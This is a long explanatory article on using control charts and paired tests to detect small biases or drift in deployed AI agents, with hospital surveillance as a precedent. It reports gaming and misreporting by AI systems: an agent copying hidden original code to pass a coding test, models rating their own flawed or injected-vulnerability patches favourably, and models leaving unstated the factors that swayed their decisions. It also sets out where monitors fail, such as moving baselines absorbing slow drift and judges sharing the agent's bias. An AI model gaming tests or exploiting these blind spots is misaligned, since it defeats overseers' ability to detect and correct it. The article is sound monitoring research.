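Cecil and colleagues examined the national regulator's files on alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, pursued 154 of 204 alerts and asked the hospitals to investigate. In 69% of the pursued cases, the hospital found care that could be improved, and in 25% it thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half of the investigations found problems with coding, the labels that clerks give to diagnoses and treatments. Coding was the only explanation in 14% of the investigations, and an unusual mix of patients was the only explanation in 2%.

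The 69% figure doesn't measure the system's accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of hospitals with real problems that get an alert, and calculating it would require investigating hospitals that got none. The figure also doesn't show what share of alerts was correct, because a hospital may find a late scan or a badly kept fluid chart that didn't cause any of the extra deaths.

Investigators who look hard enough will find problems in care almost anywhere. Hospitals typically reported on 24 patients per alert. Cecil and colleagues cite a separate review whose reviewers judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths at every hospital they sampled. If 5% of deaths are avoidable, a random set of 24 deaths has a 71% chance of including at least one avoidable death. Improvable care is a looser standard than an avoidable death, so the closeness of this result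 to the 69% for improvable care is partly a coincidence. But the calculation shows how high that figure could be even if the alerts carried no information.

The reviewers also knew that an alert had occurred, which could have made them more likely to see faults. Hospitals with repeated alerts for the same condition reported deficient care less often (52%) than those with single alerts (75%). We'd expect the opposite if persistent bad care caused the repeated alerts, although the numbers are small. Cecil and colleagues suggest comparing case notes from hospitals with and without alerts, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

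### Did the alerts save lives?

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, followed death rates before and after 172 of the alerts. Risk-adjusted mortality rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert. Mortality then fell by 61% in the nine months after the alert and reached the expected level within 18 months.

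Most of that fall came too early for the alert to have caused it. In the three months before the alert, these hospitals had 1.89 times the expected deaths for the condition concerned. In the next three months, before most had received the letter, they had 1.29 times the expected deaths. Some hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted before the letter arrived. Changes to the coding after an alert explain very little of the fall, because they hardly altered the adjusted risk where the researchers checked.

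*Regression to the mean* could explain much of the improvement. Alerts follow unusually bad results, and if part of that was due to chance, the next results will usually be better whatever anyone does. At least some of the alerts were probably due to chance. With 135 trusts and 122 charts each, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 16 false alarms a year, or 49 over three years. That is 19% of the 255 alerts in that period, and Cecil and colleagues say the true share may be higher because some trusts have higher underlying mortality than others.

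A buyer could easily make the same mistake with a purchasing agent. Just before a false alarm, an unbiased agent's scores average about 0.1σ, the same as the leaning agent's, because the total crosses the limit only when chance produces scores that resemble the lean. If the buyer then rewrites the instructions, the scores will average zero again, and the new instructions will seem to have fixed a problem that never existed. To avoid this, the buyer could score about 1,100 new orders before changing anything, which costs about $5,500 if the lean is real.

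### Investigating an alarm

The hospital alerts led to reviews of 3,856 sets of patient notes between 2011 and 2013, and the regulator typically kept a case open for 23 weeks. Investigations take a lot of work, so it makes sense to check the simplest explanations first. Mohammed and colleagues recommend looking at data collection, the mix of cases, the facilities and the quality of care. For the purchasing agent, the buyer might check for a wrong supplier code or an out-of-date price, then ask whether the company has started ordering more of the goods for which this supplier is the best choice. The buyer might then look at changes to the software and the agent's stored notes, and finally at the model itself.

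Two dozen orders are far too few to confirm a lean of 0.1σ, which is the chart's purpose, but a reviewer who reads them may notice that the agent keeps citing the same old note. That would explain the lean and suggest a remedy. The reviewer should also read a similar number of orders from a period with no alarm, without knowing which period each order came from. The hospital investigations lacked this comparison, which would be much easier to arrange with an AI agent's logs. Unlike a surgeon, who can't repeat a past operation, a buyer can also test the explanation by giving the agent an old order again with the note removed.

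Steiner and colleagues want an independent assessor with clinical knowledge to examine the deaths behind an alarm, because the fault may lie with someone else on the team or with the decision to operate. Sometimes the assessor will find a risk factor missing from the model. Steiner and colleagues recommend adding it if it consistently explains the difference, but they are wary of factors that depend on the surgeon's own judgement, such as how difficult a patient's arteries are to operate on. A surgeon who rates every case as difficult, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than expected. An agent that supplies its own estimates of how urgent or unusual an order is could distort its baseline in the same way, so those estimates need to come from another source.

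England's newest system applies several of these lessons. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, has introduced CUSUM-based monitoring of maternity units, according to HTN's *NHS England to roll out system to detect potential safety issues* (2025). Its first measures are stillbirths and newborn deaths at full term, because poor care is a likely cause and hospitals record them consistently, according to NHS England's *Annex 4*. A unit that gets a signal must carry out a safety check within eight working days, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*.

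Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies* reports that the system would have detected signals at East Kent, Nottingham and other places with known failures. Like the early work on Shipman, this is a test on known cases, and it doesn't show how many safe units would also have signalled. NHS England's *Annex 3* says a signal should prompt an investigation but doesn't necessarily mean a unit is unsafe. It also warns staff that when the chart resets after a signal, the problem may still be there.

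## How can an agent's actions be turned into a number worth adding up?

A chart of surgical results can add up deaths because hospitals record every one. Most of what people mean by an agent's values leaves no such record. For example, nobody records how far a stationery order favoured one supplier. A chart detects only what its score measures, so a CUSUM of OpenAI's release tests would have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which none of the tests measured.

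### One sequence, one score

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes treating everything a deployed model does as one long sequence, in which each interaction can depend on earlier ones. Each entry, Xₜ, holds the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback that followed from a user or a tool. A score then reduces the entry to a single number:

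Sₜ = φ(Xₜ, everything before t).

An alarm goes off the first time a running statistic of the scores, such as a CUSUM, exceeds its limit. This tests for a change in the system's behaviour rather than judging whether one answer is good.

A reviewer needs the purchasing agent's history to judge its orders, because an order that looks tilted towards the supplier may complete a set the company has already half bought. Xie also recommends basing scores on the record an outside analyst can see, because internal states differ between models and are often inaccessible.

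The proposal is a discussion article without experiments, and it leaves φ unspecified because no single score suits every task. Most of the effort in detecting a small bias goes into choosing φ.

### What to compare an action with

One option is to subtract the expected outcome from the actual one, as risk-adjusted charts in surgery do. Suppose a model of past purchases gives the supplier a 30% chance of winning a particular order. If the agent picks the supplier, the order scores +0.7, and otherwise it scores −0.3. A bias that raised the supplier's share of such orders from 30% to 34% would raise the average score by 0.04, or about 0.09 standard deviations. Nobody has to judge the individual order to compute this score. But if the supplier has cut its prices and the model doesn't account for that, every score is too high and the chart raises an alarm about an agent that is working correctly.

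Where there is no outcome to count, a *judge model* can rate the action. It has to score which way the action leans and how far, not just whether it is acceptable. It also helps to hide from the judge whatever the agent might be biased about. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) studied whether agents that search for products, hotels and papers favour particular websites. The judge checked each search result against the user's requirements one at a time, with web addresses and site names removed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human raters was 0.65 to 0.75, about the same as the humans' agreement with each other.

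A score should also measure only one narrow trait. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately changed a model by training it on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run with questions on seven aspects of alignment, the overall score didn't move, although the model had become clearly more self-interested. When only one of seven independent, equally noisy scores has shifted, detecting the shift in their average takes seven times as many observations as detecting it in that score alone.

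The third option is a *paired test*, which gives the agent the same task twice, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, and records the difference. This doesn't require knowing the right choice. Song and colleagues took two items that met the same requirements, one from a site the agent tended to favour and one from a site it tended to avoid, and swapped the site labels without changing the titles or content. They showed each version in both orders so that any preference for the first item listed would cancel out. In shopping tasks, the agent chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the favoured label, depending on which of the 12 models was used.

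Those effects are much larger than the purchasing agent's, partly because the researchers picked labels at opposite ends of each model's preferences. They can also leave the buyer with a worse item. In ordinary search results where one item met one fewer requirement than another, and the agent chose exactly one of them, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. This fell to 2% when the sites were swapped.

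A seller's name can be relevant when a listing leaves out the price. In such cases, some agents reasoned that a favoured retailer is usually cheap, and adding the same price to both listings lowered that retailer's selection rate by 3 to 28 points. A human buyer might make the same guess, and it might be right. Both listings should therefore contain everything the instructions ask about before anyone treats a paired difference as bias.

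A name swap can also miss part of a bias. If the agent prefers the way the supplier writes its listings, that preference stays with the text when the names are swapped, so the measured difference doesn't include it. To cover more features at once, a tester can randomise them, as Allouah and colleagues did with position, price, ratings, reviews and badges in their mock store. The tester can then estimate the effect of each feature separately, but this takes more runs.

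### How pairing shortens detection

Suppose the buyer replays each order twice, once as it was and once with the supplier's and a rival's names exchanged. A reviewer scores both runs on how far the choice favours the offer that was originally the supplier's. Some of the noise belongs to the order itself, for example an ambiguous description or the reviewer's mistaken idea of the delivery time. Call this part u. It is the same in both runs, while the lean changes sign:

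x = δ + u + e and x′ = −δ + u + e′.

Half the difference between them is

(x − x′)/2 = δ + (e − e′)/2,

and u has gone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, bases paired comparisons of models on the general rule, which is that the variance of a difference A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The more the two scores rise and fall together, the less noise remains. If each score has standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the halved difference has a standard deviation of σ√((1 − ρ)/2).

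The table gives the average delay for a CUSUM tuned to the purchasing agent's lean of 0.1σ, with one false alarm per 10,000 observations. A pair counts as one observation.

| Design | Noise per observation | Observations to detect the lean | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single orders | 1σ | 605 | 605 |
| Pairs, correlation 0 | 0.71σ | 370 | 730 |
| Pairs, correlation 0.5 | 0.5σ | 220 | 430 |
| Pairs, correlation 0.9 | 0.22σ | 59 | 120 |

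Pairing greatly reduces the number of runs needed if the two runs share most of their variation, but doesn't reduce it if they share none. Swapping the names works better than deleting the supplier's name from the second run, because deletion leaves a difference of δ with twice the noise of the halved difference from swapping. At a correlation of 0.5, deletion therefore needs 605 pairs.

Perhaps the biggest advantage, which the table leaves out, is that the reviewer doesn't need to know what the instructions really supported. An agent that ignores names has an average difference of zero by construction. If a reviewer consistently overrates the original offer, the same mistake occurs in both runs and cancels out in the difference.

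Wang shows the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable when the analysis ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points. If each model also answers every problem many times and the analyst averages the results, 2 to 4 points is enough. The purchasing agent's buyer could likewise replay each pair several times and average the results.

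Replays measure the agent's behavior only under the conditions tested. Kaplan found that a model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, behaved normally on questions about self-interest as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice. A buyer who tests the agent with long reasoning, then shortens the reasoning in daily use to save money, could miss the bias completely.

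### Actions, runs and copies

The score can describe a single action, a whole run, or everything that many copies of a model do. Single actions give the most observations, but they aren't always separate pieces of evidence. If an agent places 25 orders in a session after reading the same notes and price list, their errors will tend to point the same way. With n scores and an average correlation of ρ between them, the number of independent scores that would carry the same information is

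n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1 between orders in the same session, 25 orders carry only as much information as 7.4 independent ones. The simplest precaution is to treat the session as the unit and add up session averages. Kaplan similarly counts six rewordings of a test question as one unit, and Song and colleagues do the same with all the comparisons from one user request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard error formulas for clustered data and for data that are both paired and clustered.

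Some biases show up only across a whole run. An agent might stop searching once it finds an acceptable offer from a favored supplier, but keep looking when the first acceptable offer comes from someone else. Each search and order would score zero on its own. A score for the whole run, such as the number of offers the agent looked at before buying from each supplier, would show the bias.

At the other extreme, a developer can pool the scores of every copy of a model. The copies share any bias from training, but much of their noise is separate. Suppose 20 companies use the purchasing agent and each places 1,000 orders a week. One company's chart takes 605 orders, or about four days, to detect the bias. A pooled chart receives 20,000 orders a week, so it needs a higher limit (h of about 68) to keep to one false alarm every ten weeks. It then takes about 1,200 orders to detect the bias, which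 arrive in ten hours. If the bias loses $5 per order, the companies together lose about $6,000 before the pooled alarm, compared with $60,000 if each waits for its own chart's alarm.

The gain is smaller if the copies share noise as well as bias, for instance because they all read the same out-of-date catalogue. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, 20 copies provide about as much information as four independent ones.

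Pooling also hides a lean that only one copy has. If a stray note in one company's memory files causes the lean, the average over 20 companies is only 0.005σ, and a fixed-size test with 5% error rates would need about 440,000 pooled orders, or 22 weeks. The same test on that company's orders alone would take just over a week. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found this effect in a simulation where an AI product's quality fell on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, while one that tracked each topic separately did. It makes sense to run both pooled and per-company charts, but a single customer can't do the pooling. The developer or a shared auditor would have to collect scores from the companies.

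### When the judge is wrong

A judge's random errors add to σ, so the chart takes longer to detect a bias. This was a minor problem in Kaplan's experiments, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in each comparison and most of the rest came from the models under test. A perfect judge would have reduced the number of questions needed by at most a sixth.

Errors do more harm when the judge gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose it flags 90% of the orders that favour the supplier, but also 20% of those that don't. The unbiased agent's true rate of 50% is then measured as 55%, and the leaning agent's 54% as 57.8%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.8, so a reviewer needs about twice as many orders to detect it.

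A constant error is more dangerous. If a judge rates every order 0.1σ too favourable to the supplier, an unbiased agent looks exactly like the leaning one. The opposite error makes the leaning agent look unbiased. Kaplan points out that such errors cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change.

Adding up a judge's scores works only while the judge stays the same, and a judge is usually a model that another company can update. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, most scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answers were unchanged. To detect such changes, Li keeps a set of human-scored items and has the current judge rescore one at regular intervals. Because the items and their human scores stay fixed, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores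 means the judge has changed. With 200 items and a check at every fifth position in the stream, this method detected the change of model in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and a check at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

If a judge model shares the agent's bias, the bias won't show up on the chart, and the same is true of a human reviewer who shares it. Such shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

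Using judges from several companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same items when they choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one standard test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula for correlated scores, the three together gave as much information as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from weaker open models gave as much as about 3.5. Combining six frontier judges with five weaker ones gave the most, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but the majority vote of the three frontier judges was still more accurate.

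The most accurate panel may not be the best one for detecting a small bias, because its members, and quite possibly the agent, share its few remaining errors.

### Judges that go easy on themselves

The easiest way to score an agent's actions is to ask the agent after each one whether it did the right thing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated an action either in the conversation where it had just taken the action or in a new conversation where the user presented it. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was part of their own earlier turn.

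In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and then rated them. The chance that a correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one was 0.99 when the models rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they did so in a follow-up turn, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Guessing would give 0.5. In another experiment, models were five times as likely to approve a patch containing a vulnerability that hidden instructions in the code had led them to write.

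It mattered whether the action was in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently help either.

A developer who tested the follow-up format on a fixed set of examples could easily overlook the problem, because that format also scored 0.99 when the judges rated patches that another model had written. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect is in long sessions.

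A judge that overrated every action equally would do little harm to a before-and-after comparison, but the models overrated their bad patches more than their good ones. A purchasing agent that rated its own orders this way would lower the scores most for the orders that leaned furthest, which would shrink the differences the chart adds up. An easy remedy is to send the order to the judge in a fresh conversation, without the agent's earlier turns.

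### Correcting a judge with a few human scores

Human scores are expensive, and a judge's scores are cheap but possibly biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. The judge scores a large number of actions, people score a small random sample that the judge scores too, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average:

corrected average = judge's average on everything + average of (human − judge) on the sample.

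Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of the purchasing agent's orders and finds an average lean of 0.18σ. People and the judge then both score another 500 orders chosen at random, and the people's scores average 0.08σ lower than the judge's. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected lean of 0.10σ.

The correction has its own uncertainty, which depends on how closely the judge follows the humans from order to order. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2σ². The variance of the corrected average is then

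σ²/10,000 + 0.2σ²/500 = 0.0005σ²,

which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.044σ. The 500 human scores alone would have a margin of 0.088σ, nearly as large as the lean. To match the combined estimate without a judge, people would have to score 2,000 orders.

The benefit disappears with a worse judge. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference is as noisy as the human scores, and the buyer would do slightly better to ignore the judge. The method also treats the human scores as correct, so if the human scorers share the agent's bias, the correction will reproduce it.

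A yes-or-no judge needs a slightly different correction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often the judge returns "yes" when the correct answer is yes and when it is no, and the test accounts for both rates. For the judge in the earlier example, an observed "yes" rate of 57.8% converts to (57.8 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 54%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the idea from a single estimate to continuous monitoring. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the glide software library, simulates this monitoring. Each week a judge checks 100 conversations for made-up statements, and people check 20 of them. The true rate is 28% and the alarm threshold is 30%, but the judge overstates the rate by 10 points, so the uncorrected estimate would have exceeded the threshold from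 the start even though the system was healthy. The corrected monitor raised no alarms in all 50 weeks.

In a second simulation, the true rate began to climb after week 15, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. One reason for the delay is that the monitor tracks the average since launch, so the good early weeks offset the later bad ones. A CUSUM's reset at zero is meant to prevent this.

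### Biases nobody thought to look for

A name swap finds a preference for a supplier only if someone suspects that names matter. Testing many features reduces the need to guess, but each feature needs its own chart, and every extra chart can raise a false alarm. If the buyer ran 100 charts at the old limit of 38.9, there would be a false alarm about every 100 orders, or ten a week. Raising each chart's limit to about 84 brings the overall rate back to one per 10,000 orders, but finding the preference then takes about 1,500 orders instead of 605. That's a fairly small increase for watching 100 features, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of charts.

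A language model can suggest the directions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 example cases from a task such as screening job applicants and asked it to propose features that might sway a decision. The model then wrote two versions of each case, one with the feature and one without. A second check removed 42% of the proposals because the two versions also differed in other ways. The researchers ran paired tests of the remaining features on growing samples. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to show an effect and stopped early when the evidence was strong, which cut the cost by about a third. Because they were testing many features, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of features. Song and colleagues, who tested many websites, used a looser standard, aiming to keep false findings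 to about 5% or less of the preferences they reported.

In hiring, the search found shifts of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points by gender and by names associated with an ethnic group, about the same size as the purchasing agent's lean from 50 orders in 100 to 54. The search also found effects that earlier studies hadn't looked for, including Spanish fluency in hiring and formal writing in loan applications. The models rarely gave these features as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A monitor that only read the model's reasoning would usually have missed the effect of religion.

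The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases planted through a model's instructions. It can't find a bias that the proposing model doesn't suggest. With 766 to 2,500 cases per feature and a strict threshold, it will also miss many biases smaller than a few points.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares agents' behaviour without starting from a list of suspected problems. The tool splits the trajectories of two or more groups, such as different models on the same test, into single actions. For each action, a language model writes one short line on what the agent did and another on why, leaving out task-specific details. The tool turns these summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together, and colours the areas where one group has many more points than the others. A person then clicks on a few points in those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

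On Commit0, a programming test in which agents rebuild deleted code, the map showed a cluster of actions that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was finding the original code in the project's version history and copying it, which nobody had known was possible. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost more than 12 points each. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the same kind of action from a different test as routine, and flagged the problem only after it was given a report of the exploit.

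Across three tests, a person reviewing actions in the tool's suggested order reached a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions. In random order, it took 6, 91 and 29 actions, so the tool reduced the number to review by a factor of 6 to 23. Adding six of the examples it found to a judge's instructions helped GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 detect cheating but made GPT-5.4 mini worse at it.

Hodoscope looks for unusual kinds of action, but the purchasing agent's bias is a slight change in how often it makes an ordinary choice. The summaries would also have to keep suppliers' names, or every purchase would be summarised as "placed an order". Even then, a shift from 50% to 54% would barely change the colour of the map, which is a visual guide rather than a statistical test. The tool is better suited to finding something to score, and a CUSUM can then track that score on new orders.

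The signal also weakens when every group misbehaves equally often, as Zhong and colleagues note. Of the 12 websites that Song and colleagues saw most often, only Amazon and eBay were each avoided by one model and preferred by others. On the other ten, no model avoided a site that another preferred, so comparing models could easily miss a preference they all share.

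## What should the agent be compared with, if it was biased from the start or is meant to learn?

If the purchasing agent has been biased towards the supplier since its first order, a baseline made from its early orders includes that bias. The CUSUM then raises no more alarms than it would for an unbiased agent, even though the bias costs $5,000 a week. If the developer then fixed the bias, a chart that detects shifts in either direction would raise an alarm about the fix.

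A control chart detects change, which measurement laboratories have long distinguished from error. NIST, the US national measurement institute, tells laboratories in its *Standard Operating Procedure for Control Charts of Check Standards* (2019) to set a baseline by measuring the same reference object on at least 12 different days. If later measurements stay within the chart's limits, the process is "in control", which means only that it is consistent with the laboratory's own past results. For a full check of bias, NIST recommends getting the object's value from an outside accredited laboratory.

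The reference can also become inaccurate. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* charts repeated measurements of a kilogram weight, with a baseline from before 1985. After a small, lasting shift, only a few points crossed the limits of the Shewhart chart, but an EWMA of the same data crossed its limits repeatedly after 1986. One possible cause, according to NIST, is damage to a reference standard or a change in its value. The chart alone can't show whether the measuring process or the reference changed.

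### Four references

A buyer could compare the purchasing agent with four things.

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past scores | A change since the baseline period | A bias the agent already had, or whether the agent or the orders changed |
| A frozen earlier version, given the same orders | A change in the agent, even if the orders have changed too | A bias that both versions share |
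| Other models or people doing the same task | A bias peculiar to this agent, even from the first day | A bias that the others share |
| A written standard applied by judges | A bias from the first day, even one that every agent shares | A bias in choices the standard leaves open, or one that the judges share |

The buyer can keep a frozen copy of the agent from a known date and give the copy and the current agent the same orders. The copy has to include the agent's instructions and stored notes as well as the model, because a frozen model that reads the current notes will pick up any lean in them. A test with 5% error rates needs about 1,100 pairs of orders to detect a new lean of 0.1σ if the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2,200 if the scores are uncorrelated.

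The comparison has to track the direction in which choices change. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler statistic, the share of test requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or asking a human. This can expose an agent that has started to act where it used to ask. But if two versions each choose at random between two tied suppliers, they will disagree on 50% of orders, and they will still disagree on 50% if one of them starts choosing the favoured supplier 54% of the time.

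A frozen version may also be unavailable. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models through Anthropic's web interface, which gave no permanent version identifiers, so it could identify the models only by their displayed names and the time of each test. Comparing an agent with a frozen version also shows only which way the agent has changed. For example, when an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between rows of the page, the old version was no more correct than the new one.

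Comparing an agent with other models can reveal a bias it had from the start, provided they don't share it. Allouah and colleagues estimated how a product's position on the page affected its odds of selection, with everything else held equal. For GPT-4.1, the odds were 3.1 times as high in the first column as in the fourth. For Claude Sonnet 4, they were about a quarter lower in the first column, so comparing the two models would expose the difference. But both models favoured the top row over the bottom one, by a factor of 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 3.4 for Claude, so the same comparison would make each model's preference for the top row look nearly normal.

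Models share other errors too. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These figures measure errors that vary from question to question, and models could share those without all favouring the same supplier. Still, agreement between models is weak evidence that none of them is biased.

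People make more independent mistakes, though they have biases too. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between pairs of products. The order in which people viewed the products shifted their choices by 4 percentage points, and a nudge such as a "best seller" label shifted them by 9.9 points. Across the models, such effects reached 90 points or more. Comparison with people makes a bias of that size obvious, but it would not expose the purchasing agent, whose bias moves its choices from 50% to 54%, the same 4 points by which viewing order shifted people's choices. A difference from people also isn't always an error. The shoppers in this experiment had no stated preferences, so an agent that gave price more weight than people did wasn't clearly wrong.

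An agent's choices can be checked against a written standard without a baseline period or a comparison with anyone else's behavior. Allouah and colleagues showed agents a set of products that were identical except that one was cheaper, so any other choice was a mistake. When the discount was only 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25% of the time.

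Most purchases aren't so clear. When two suppliers are nearly tied, a standard for single orders permits either choice, so the buyer also needs a standard for many orders together, such as that tied suppliers should each win about half the time. Swapping the suppliers' names applies another such standard, that a supplier's name shouldn't affect the choice.

### When the agent is supposed to change

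A buyer may want the purchasing agent to learn. If the supplier starts delivering two days faster, a good agent will choose it more often, and the supplier's share of orders will climb. This increase would always count as drift against a *fixed baseline*, but would soon count as normal against a *moving baseline*, which the buyer recalculates from recent orders. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both, comparing one stream of data with a permanent reference set and another with its own immediate past.

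A fixed reference can become badly out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. A surgeon with typical patients and twice the average death rate would by then have had fewer deaths than the formula predicted.

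*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on simulated agents that learn from each other. Five agents running GPT-4o mini each started with the answers to a different part of a 50-question bank. Only ten of the answers could change over time, like the answer to a question about today's weather, and most agents could learn the new answer only by asking another agent. At each step, an agent asked one of the others five questions and could store the replies in its memory.

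Agents that kept their first answer to each question were soon right only about 20% of the time on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that overwrote old answers and preferred recent memories did much better. Preventing the agents from learning would therefore have made them easier to monitor but bad at the changing questions.

The researchers reduced the group's answers at each step to a single number, so that steps with similar answers had similar numbers, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When the baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only adapting to a changing world. When the baseline moved to cover the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

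### How a moving baseline absorbs a bias

The moving baseline has no way to tell learning from any other lasting change. Helm and colleagues proved that it eventually absorbs both. Suppose the chart compares each score with the average of the previous w scores, and from some moment on every score is higher by δ. At first the window contains only old scores, so the gap is δ. After j more scores, a share j/w of the window is new, and the average gap has shrunk to

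δ(1 − j/w).

Once w scores have followed the shift, the window contains only scores from after it. The δ in the latest score then cancels the δ in the baseline, so the alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate it had before the shift and stays there. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that the shift changes only their average.

Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM that uses the same moving baseline also stops gaining evidence once the window has filled with new scores. It keeps only the evidence it collected while the shift was entering the window.

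If the purchasing agent suddenly develops a lean of 0.1σ and the window holds 200 orders, the gap between its new orders and the window's average falls from 0.1σ to zero over the next 200 orders. After the first 100, the gap is smaller than the chart's allowance of 0.05σ, so the sum stops growing on average. By then it has gained about 2.5σ on average, and an alarm requires 38.9σ. With a fixed baseline, the same chart takes about 605 orders to detect the same lean. For the average gain to reach 38.9σ, the window would have to hold about 3,100 orders, which is three weeks of purchases.

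A steady drift is different, because the moving baseline always lags behind it. Suppose the agent's accumulating notes unintentionally make each order lean 0.001σ further towards the supplier than the one before. The orders in a 200-order window are about 100 orders old on average, so the latest order is only about 0.1σ above the baseline. The gap stays that small however long the drift lasts. After 10,000 orders, the agent's lean has grown by 10σ and costs the buyer $500 an order, yet a three-sigma rule on the moving baseline still flags only about two orders in a thousand.

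A fixed baseline makes this drift easy to detect. By the 3,000th order, the three-sigma rule would be flagging half of orders, and a CUSUM would usually raise an alarm after roughly 300 orders, when the lean was still about 0.3σ. A CUSUM on the moving baseline would also find the drift, somewhat later, because the constant gap of 0.1σ is larger than the allowance. But if the drift were half as fast, the allowance would cancel the gap of 0.05σ, and the sum would have no tendency to rise even though the agent would still move 5σ in 10,000 orders.

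One improvement is to leave a gap between the baseline and the orders under test. Disease surveillance systems use a short gap. The alerting methods in *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* compare each day with a seven-day baseline that ends two days earlier, so that the start of an outbreak is less likely to raise the baseline. If the purchasing agent's 200-order window ended 2,000 orders ago, the drift of 0.001σ per order would produce a difference of 2.1σ instead of 0.1σ. A sudden lean of 0.1σ would show at its full size for two weeks, which is usually long enough for a CUSUM to find it. However, an average of only 200 orders is too uncertain a baseline for such a sensitive chart. The gap also means that legitimate learning would count as a deviation for two weeks.

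### Can a monitor allow learning and still catch slow drift?

Helm and colleagues also show that comparing an agent with a moving baseline can miss deliberate change if the change is slow enough. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both allow legitimate learning and catch every possible slow drift.

The researchers proved only that a moving baseline misses some slow drifts, and that a fixed baseline raises false alarms when legitimate learning moves the scores beyond its limits. The first proof requires scores that are independent and have the same distribution whenever nothing is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulated agents didn't behave this way. They expect the result to extend to scores with some dependence over time. The proof also relies on assumptions about how drift affects the measured number, which they did not derive from the agents'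 behaviour.

The conjecture is also about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that ordinary, accidental drift will escape detection. Helm and colleagues suggest that for any particular pattern of slow drift, someone could design a monitor that catches it, but they haven't proved that either.

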